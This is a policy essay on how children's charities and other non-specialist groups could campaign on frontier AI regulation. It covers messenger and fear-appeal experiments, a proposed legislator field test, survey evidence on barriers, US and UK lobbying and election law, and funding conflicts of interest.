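The Republican in Berinsky's experiment had no obvious reason to defend a Democratic president's law, which probably made the correction more credible. With about 1,600 participants in five groups, the gap between the Republican and the Democrat is probably real, but the gap between the Republican and the nonpartisan source is too small to interpret. By analogy, a technology executive who supports strict rules, or a conservative family group that supports audits, might persuade people whom an AI safety group could not. Clergy and parents might also seem disinterested, but audiences may doubt that they understand the technology. The participants were correcting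 a belief about a well-known law, which is a different task from judging an unfamiliar one.

Frightening messages can make people more sympathetic to a cause but less willing to act on it. In experiments with 101,451 people, Adam Seth Levine and Reuben Kline added to an environmental group's email a paragraph on how climate change threatened either the reader's health or their food supply. Both versions made readers more favourable to environmental action, but the health version made them 13% less willing to sign a petition and the food version 15% less. In a later experiment, people were more likely to sign when the email described the health benefits of acting.

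A charity's email about AI-assisted bioweapons could likewise increase supporters' concern but lead to fewer calls to legislators. The charity could test this cheaply by sending randomly chosen supporters a version about what safety tests would achieve, and comparing how many calls each group makes.

Parents may find a manipulative chatbot less abstract than a bioweapon, so linking frontier risks to harms to children could make them care about testing in general. It could also persuade them that the problem is only about children, and they might then be satisfied with rules that cover only child safety. Researchers could not distinguish these two reactions in an experiment that measured only support for "AI regulation".

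### An experiment that would test non-specialist groups

None of the field experiments above concerned AI, and none compared a specialist group with a group speaking outside its field. A direct test could work as follows:

1. A children's charity and a specialist AI group agree on a true, one-page message in support of a frontier AI bill, including independent audits.
2. They prepare another version that adds how the same audits could find harms to children.
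3. Chance decides which legislators hear from the charity, which hear from the specialist group and which hear from neither, and which version each contacted legislator gets.
4. Researchers record meetings, cosponsorship, amendments and votes, and note whether legislators support the audit clause or only the protections for children.

Comparing the two groups would show whether the charity's name adds anything. Researchers could also vary whether the charity mentions its lack of AI expertise, since admitting this might make it more credible on the clauses it does understand.

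The main obstacle is sample size. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 12-point difference between the two messengers, researchers would need about 270 legislators for each, or 540 in total, and the US House has only 435 members. Detecting a 5-point difference would require nearly 1,600 for each. A test across many states with similar AI bills is more realistic, because the United States has more than 7,000 state legislators. Assigning each state to a single messenger would also reduce the problem of legislators sharing information, but researchers would then need many states.

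### From a school bullying bill to frontier AI

Bergan expects constituents' calls to have smaller effects on well-publicised and polarising issues. Michigan's anti-bullying bill got little media coverage, and the parties had no clear positions on it. Its opponents included a conservative Christian group and some Republicans who thought it would promote gay rights, but legislators faced nothing like the lobbying that OpenAI and other companies directed at California's AI bills.

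Members of Congress also hear from far more people than state legislators do. *Writing Your Representatives* cites an estimate of 1,000 to 1,500 contacts a week per member in 2013. Twenty-two calls over two weeks, as in Michigan, would have been about 1% of the total. The post scales up the state results to make a rough guess that passing a federal version of a law like SB 53 would cost about $58 million, mostly in volunteers' time. Its model assumes that every message adds to the effect, which is hard to reconcile with the Michigan finding that 65 calls worked no better than 22. It also uses a simple doubling to allow for the greater attention that Congress receives.

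Opposing contacts could cancel each other out. If parents' calls move a legislator 12 points towards a bill and calls from worried small businesses move the same legislator 12 points away, the two campaigns have no net effect. Each side might still be right to call, because stopping would help the other. The state experiments measured the effect of one side's campaign, so they are of little use for predicting how opposing campaigns would combine.

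Frontier AI policy also differs in its technical detail. A caller can ask for a vote for or against a bill, but much of the dispute is about individual clauses, such as who chooses an auditor or which state laws remain in force. For example, phone calls to California's governor about SB 1047 were unlikely to resolve his objection to regulating models by size.

State bills on chatbots and children are probably the closest match to the Michigan experiment, since legislators can easily understand the harm and parents have an obvious reason to call. Rules on catastrophic risk are a weaker match, although a legislator who has not taken a position may still be open to persuasion. The fight over preemption in Congress is the weakest match, because party leaders, governors and large companies have all taken sides.

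In Congress, a committee chair can stop a bill before it reaches the legislators whose votes constituents could change. A group with members in the chair's district could ask them to call the chair, but the experiments measured average effects across many legislators, so they don't show how one powerful chair would respond.

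## What groups say holds them back, and what the law allows

Unlike the groups in the cases above, most civil society organisations have not decided to work on AI policy. In surveys and interviews, they mostly blame a lack of money, skilled staff and access to decisions. Charity law also restricts lobbying, but in the United States and in England and Wales it lets a small charity lobby more than some trustees realise.

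### What surveys and interviews found

CIVICUS, a global alliance of civil society organisations, surveyed its members about AI for a report published in 2026. In the survey, 17% said their organisations try to influence AI, about a third said they would like to, and nearly half said they do no such work. CIVICUS's *Introduction and Methodology* lists 293 responses, which would mean about 50 active organisations and roughly 100 interested ones. The question covered all AI, including police facial recognition, so the number working on frontier models is probably much smaller.

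Respondents said a lack of money also left them short of skills, because they could not afford to hire staff or consultants. A Ugandan organisation could not pay to attend the conferences where it might meet policymakers. A respondent in Nigeria said the country had too few people able to audit a company's AI system. Many respondents also saw secrecy as an obstacle to holding anyone to account, with 45% citing organisations that don't disclose when and how they use AI and 38% citing developers that don't explain how their systems work.

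In February 2026, the European AI & Society Fund and Civitates, which together fund over 80 organisations working on technology, published a study of the shortage of technical skills in Europe (Civitates, *February 2026 newsletter*, 2026). They concluded that too few organisations can investigate AI products, and they want the EU, national governments and foundations to pay for more of this work.

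The study's brief, the European AI & Society Fund's *Strengthening technical expertise in civil society in Europe* (2025), offered up to €13,500 for about 20 days' work and allowed the researcher to find interviewees through the funders' own networks. The funders already suspected that charities lacked money for technologists, offered them dull projects and few chances of promotion, and lost them to technology companies. Funders and the groups they fund also have an interest in finding that the field needs more funding. The conclusion may well be right, but the study is weak evidence of how common the problem is.

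For *Beyond Code*, Ki, Long and colleagues (2024), students at the Geneva Graduate Institute, contacted 17 organisations and interviewed six in May and June 2024. The interviewees had taken part in negotiations on the EU AI Act or the Council of Europe's convention on AI. They said that lawyers to draft amendments and full-time technical experts were expensive. Many groups borrowed expertise from academics, who had little time to spare. Online meetings saved on travel, but people who attended in person could talk to officials informally and often made progress that way.

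| Study | Who answered | Who is missing |
|---|---|---|
| CIVICUS, 2026 | 293 members, plus seven expert interviews and a focus group of eight | Organisations outside the network, and members that ignored the survey |
| European AI & Society Fund and Civitates, 2026 | Mainly people the funders could reach | Groups with no link to technology funders |
| Ki and colleagues, 2024 | Six organisations already active in AI policy | The 11 that were not interviewed, and every group that never took part |

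These samples are weak evidence about a typical children's charity or faith group in Britain or the United States. Members with no interest in AI were probably less likely to answer the CIVICUS survey, so even 17% may be too high. People explaining why they are inactive may also find it easier to cite a lack of money than to admit that AI is not a priority.

### Closed meetings

The interviews are more useful on access. The Council of Europe's first committee on AI welcomed civil society, but its successor moved much of the drafting into closed working groups. Campaigners heard the results at plenary sessions and had little time to agree on a response. They tried open letters, which one interviewee called ineffective. The European Parliament adopted a ban on mass surveillance that one interviewee's coalition had wanted, but the text agreed in closed negotiations in December 2023 did not include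 it.

These organisations had experience of AI policy, so ignorance doesn't explain why they were shut out. Ki and colleagues conclude that the barriers are institutional as well as technical. If so, training will help a charity write a better submission but won't get it into a closed meeting.

Some groups reached policymakers through personal contacts, for example by messaging parliamentary assistants on WhatsApp. Building these contacts took years and was harder for organisations far from Brussels. Larger organisations also introduced smaller ones to policymakers when the smaller group had relevant experience, such as with migration.

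A group with a permanent seat may still have no vote. ANEC represents consumers in the European bodies that write technical standards, including standards that will spell out parts of the AI Act. It can give an opinion but has no voting rights, according to ANEC's Chiara Giovannini in *Supporting Technical Expertise to Protect Digital Rights*, the European AI & Society Fund's summary of a 2023 panel. Companies can afford to send several people to the same body through different national delegations.

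### What a poll can tell a minister

A charity without technical staff can still commission an opinion poll. In January 2025 the NSPCC published one by the polling company Savanta, which had surveyed 3,356 people across the UK. According to the NSPCC's *Over three quarters of the UK public want child safety checks*, respondents chose between two options:

- safety checks on new generative AI products, even if this delayed their release
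- a speedy release without safety checks

The first option won 78% support. Separately, 89% had some level of concern that "this type of technology may be unsafe for children".

Companies often warn that regulation will slow them down, but most respondents to the poll were willing to accept a delay. So a minister who required checks would probably not face much public anger about late products.

The poll doesn't show how long people would wait, who should do the checks or whether they should be compulsory. Respondents could not choose voluntary checks, or quick checks that caused no delay. A minister could agree with the 78% and still reject the NSPCC's main request, a legal duty of care on companies that make generative AI. The 89% also combines people who are slightly uneasy with people who are very worried.

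The poll also doesn't show whether anyone would change their vote over the issue. It is of little use to an individual MP, because 3,356 people spread over 650 constituencies is about five in each. In the New Mexico experiment described earlier, by contrast, legislators received results for their own districts.

If a sample of this size is random, its margin of error is about 1.4 percentage points, so the wording matters much more than the sampling. A charity could check how firm the support is by first giving a random half of respondents the companies' best objection, for instance that firms might launch new products in other countries. The minister could rely on the support if it fell only from 78% to 70%, but a fall to 45% would show that a campaign by the companies could turn the public against the policy.

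The NSPCC published the poll with research it had commissioned from AWO, a legal and technology consultancy, on seven risks to children. The research is more useful than the poll to an official drafting a rule, because it covers specific harms and remedies, such as removing abuse images from training data.

### How much a US charity may spend on lobbying

American charities that are tax-exempt under section 501(c)(3) may lobby but may not take part in election campaigns. By default, lobbying must not be a "substantial part" of what they do. Political Law Briefing (2026), a legal blog, calls this test vague because it depends on the facts and circumstances of each case.

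Most charities can choose a clearer test under section 501(h), which sets a limit in dollars. Churches can't, so a congregation that lobbies on AI has to live with the vaguer rule. The IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity* sets out the limits, which depend on how much the charity spends on its exempt purposes in a year. For a charity that spends $2 million, the sum is:

| Part of the charity's spending | Share it may use for lobbying | Amount |
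|---|---|---|
| First $500,000 | 20% | $100,000 |
| Next $500,000 | 15% | $75,000 |
| Next $500,000 | 10% | $50,000 |
| Last $500,000 | 5% | $25,000 |
| Total: $2 million | 12.5% | $250,000 |

A charity that spends $300,000 may use up to $60,000 of it for lobbying. The limit rises with total spending until it reaches $1 million, at $17 million of spending.

A charity may spend only a quarter of its allowance on appeals to the public, which is $62,500 for the $2 million charity. Under the Internal Revenue Code's *§ 4911*, a charity that exceeds either limit pays a tax of 25% on the excess. If this charity spent $200,000 on lobbying, half of it on public appeals, it would be within the overall limit but $37,500 over the limit for appeals, and would owe $9,375. It could also lose its tax-exempt status if it lobbied too much over a four-year period.

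When a charity asks its own members to call a legislator, the cost counts as direct lobbying, on which it can spend its whole allowance. But the cost of asking the general public to call counts towards the smaller limit, which would probably apply to the calls to constituents in the Michigan bullying campaign.

Much of what a non-specialist group might do for AI policy doesn't count at all:

- publishing nonpartisan research
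- giving technical advice to a legislative committee that has asked for it in writing
- commenting on an agency's rules, as long as the main purpose is not to influence legislation

Unpaid work by volunteers doesn't count towards the lobbying limit under the 501(h) test, according to the Minnesota Council of Nonprofits' *Nonprofit Lobbying and the 501(h) Election*. A charity can choose this test by filing a one-page form once. A $2 million charity with one policy officer would struggle to reach its limit, so for most small charities the cost of staff is a bigger obstacle than the law.

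These rules were still in force in August 2026, but Congress was considering new restrictions. In July the House Ways and Means Committee approved four nonprofit bills with only Republican votes, according to Independent Sector's *House Committee Advances Nonprofit Bills in Partisan Markup*. One would bar a nonprofit that receives any money from a foreign national from contributing to a 501(c)(4) organisation, another type of nonprofit, for the next two years. Lobbying coalitions often take that form, so a single foreign gift could prevent a charity from paying to join one. Independent Sector, which represents nonprofits and opposes the bill, thought even a House vote was highly uncertain. Any bill that has not passed will lapse when the new Congress meets in January.

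Political pressure may discourage American charities more than the spending limits do. The president has targeted the tax-exempt status of groups he sees as opponents, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nonprofits Fear Drop in Charity Work After New Trump Policy* (2026). A charity that criticises the administration's AI policy may worry about this even if it stays within those limits.

### The rules for charities in England and Wales

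In England and Wales, the law restricts why charities may lobby but sets no fixed limit on the share of their spending that goes to it. Under the Charity Commission's *Campaigning and political activity guidance for charities*, a charity may try to change the law if this supports its charitable purposes. It may put all its resources into such work for a time, but changing the law can't be its reason for existing. It may support a party's policy but not the party itself. The Commission last updated the guidance in 2022 and was still directing charities to it in *Charities and campaigning*, published in February 2026.

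Before they start, trustees must weigh the likely benefits against the costs and risks, and the work must have a reasonable chance of being effective. A children's charity can easily justify asking for tests that stop a chatbot from grooming children. It would find it harder to justify campaigning on the computing threshold in a frontier AI bill. A pandemic caused by an AI-assisted bioweapon would harm children, but it would harm everyone else too, so trustees would have to explain why their charity's involvement was a good use of its money. The American spending test applies whether or not a bill relates to the charity's mission.

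Some charities are more cautious than they need to be. The Charity Commission wrote its guidance partly because it had seen charities censor themselves. The guidance allows emotive and controversial material if the facts are accurate.

Election law adds further rules across the UK. A charity must register with the Electoral Commission if it spends more than £10,000 on regulated campaign activity in the 12 months before a general election. The total includes staff costs, according to *When does electoral law apply to charities* by OSCR, the Scottish charity regulator. Registered campaigners must also record their spending and donations if they spend over £20,000 in England, or over £10,000 in Scotland, Wales or Northern Ireland, according to *Government publishes guidance on non-party campaigning* from the charity news site Civil Society.

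The law regulates spending only if people could reasonably think it was meant to influence how they vote. This includes persuading them to vote for parties or candidates that support a particular policy. A leaflet urging people to vote for candidates who back compulsory AI testing would probably qualify, but evidence sent to a select committee would not. According to the law firm Withers' *Electoral Commission publishes new guidance for non-party campaigners*, the Electoral Commission thinks charities that follow charity law are unlikely to meet this test in most cases.

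These rules may soon get stricter. The Representation of the People Bill reached the House of Lords in September 2026. It would raise the maximum fine for breaking campaign finance law to £500,000 (Stanford, 2026, *The Government's Electoral Reform Proposals*). Most regulated campaigners would also have to check the source of any donation over £11,180, according to the UK government's *Political finance*.

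### What each route costs a small charity

Suppose a charity has one policy officer, who works 220 days a year. The days in this table are rough guesses to show the scale of each commitment, not survey findings.

| Activity | Policy officer's time | Other costs | Risk to reputation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign a letter | 1 day, or 0.5% of the year, to read the bill and consult trustees | Almost none | The charity has to defend every demand and the company it keeps |
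| Answer a consultation from casework | 8 days, or 4% | Caseworkers' time and checks on confidentiality | Low, unless a figure is wrong or someone can identify a client |
| Join a coalition | 2 days a month, or 11% | Travel and perhaps a fee | Partners may speak in the charity's name |
| Second an expert to government for six months | 110 days, or 50% | Salary, unless the host pays, and a replacement | The charity may seem to approve of what officials decide |

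A charity can read a bill's main clauses in a day before signing a letter, but it needs longer to work out how they interact. Skipping that day's reading saves very little time and makes the charity's signature less informative to legislators.

A consultation response takes more work, but the charity already has most of the material, as the Internet Watch Foundation did. A smaller helpline might have only 30 relevant calls, which is too few to show a trend but enough to describe how the harm happens. It also has to protect its callers, since a detailed story about one child in a small town may identify that child.

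Few small charities can spare their only policy officer for half a year. They could lend a caseworker to officials for three days instead, or pay for outside help. The researcher on the European skills study could earn up to €675 a day. At that rate, ten days of a technologist's time would cost €6,750, which could cover a review of one technical clause but not following a bill through a parliament.

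Coalitions can share such costs. In 2025 the European AI & Society Fund paid a legal academic to identify which parts of the EU's technology laws its grantees should defend when the Commission set out to simplify them, according to the fund's *5 lessons from our grantmaking and field building to take into 2026*. But coalition members have to agree on a text, and a small charity may spend much of its two days a month in meetings about clauses that matter mainly to other members. In the United States, two charities may also have to share a single lobbying limit if one's governing document binds it to the other's decisions on legislation.

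### Who pays, and whether it matters

A charity that wants to do more on AI usually needs a grant, and many of the likely funders have views on AI. Disha Verma, who works on technology policy in India, told CIVICUS that there is plenty of money for people who work with AI companies, set up safety institutes or design "guardrails", but none for people who argue that the police or welfare services should not use AI at all. This is one person's experience, but it shows how funding can affect policy without anyone giving orders, because it determines which groups can hire staff.

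Money from a technology company creates an obvious conflict of interest. A children's charity that gets a fifth of its income from an AI company may hesitate to criticise that company's chatbot, and legislators may discount any praise the charity gives it. Money from an AI safety funder creates a less obvious conflict. The funder may have no product to sell, but it wants attention for catastrophic risks, and the charity may start signing letters about bioweapons because the funder pays its AI officer's salary.

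Funders can reply that they mostly choose groups that already agree with them, so the fact that a charity shares its funder's views doesn't show that the funding produced those views. This is often true, and the charity's earlier statements can help to check it. If the charity asked for independent audits two years before the grant, the grant probably didn't create that position. Outsiders have more reason to be suspicious if it had never mentioned frontier models before the grant.

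Unrestricted grants offer some protection, because the charity decides how to spend them. The European AI & Society Fund gives such grants and says they let organisations change their plans as politics changes. But the charity will still want the grant renewed. Civitates' *Bridging the Tech Funding Gap* notes that few foundations in Europe pay for civil society's work on technology, so a group that offends one of them may struggle to find another.

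The two funders want the EU to give groups a share of the fees and fines it collects from online platforms. Public money would make groups less dependent on companies and foundations, but governments also have views on AI. A group that reports a platform's violations would also look less neutral if it stood to gain from the fine.

A grant can also pull a charity away from its mission even if the funder never interferes. In 2025 the European AI & Society Fund received 325 proposals for grants to hold those who misuse AI accountable, and 74% came from social justice organisations that don't mainly work on technology. Many of them may see AI harming the people they serve, or they may need money and see that funding is available for work on AI. The fund made only 15 awards, so most applicants got nothing for the time they spent on proposals.

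The best reply to the worry about drift is that AI has become part of many charities' existing work. Children were already contacting Childline about AI in 2019, and the NSPCC would have had to respond even if nobody had funded a policy post. The argument is much weaker for a charity whose clients have never raised the subject. Trustees could ask whether they would pay for at least part of the work from general donations. If they would not, the work will probably end with the grant, perhaps before officials have written the rules the charity campaigned for. *Insights from grantees* (2023) reports that groups supported by the European AI & Society Fund were still worried about medium- and long-term funding in October 2023.
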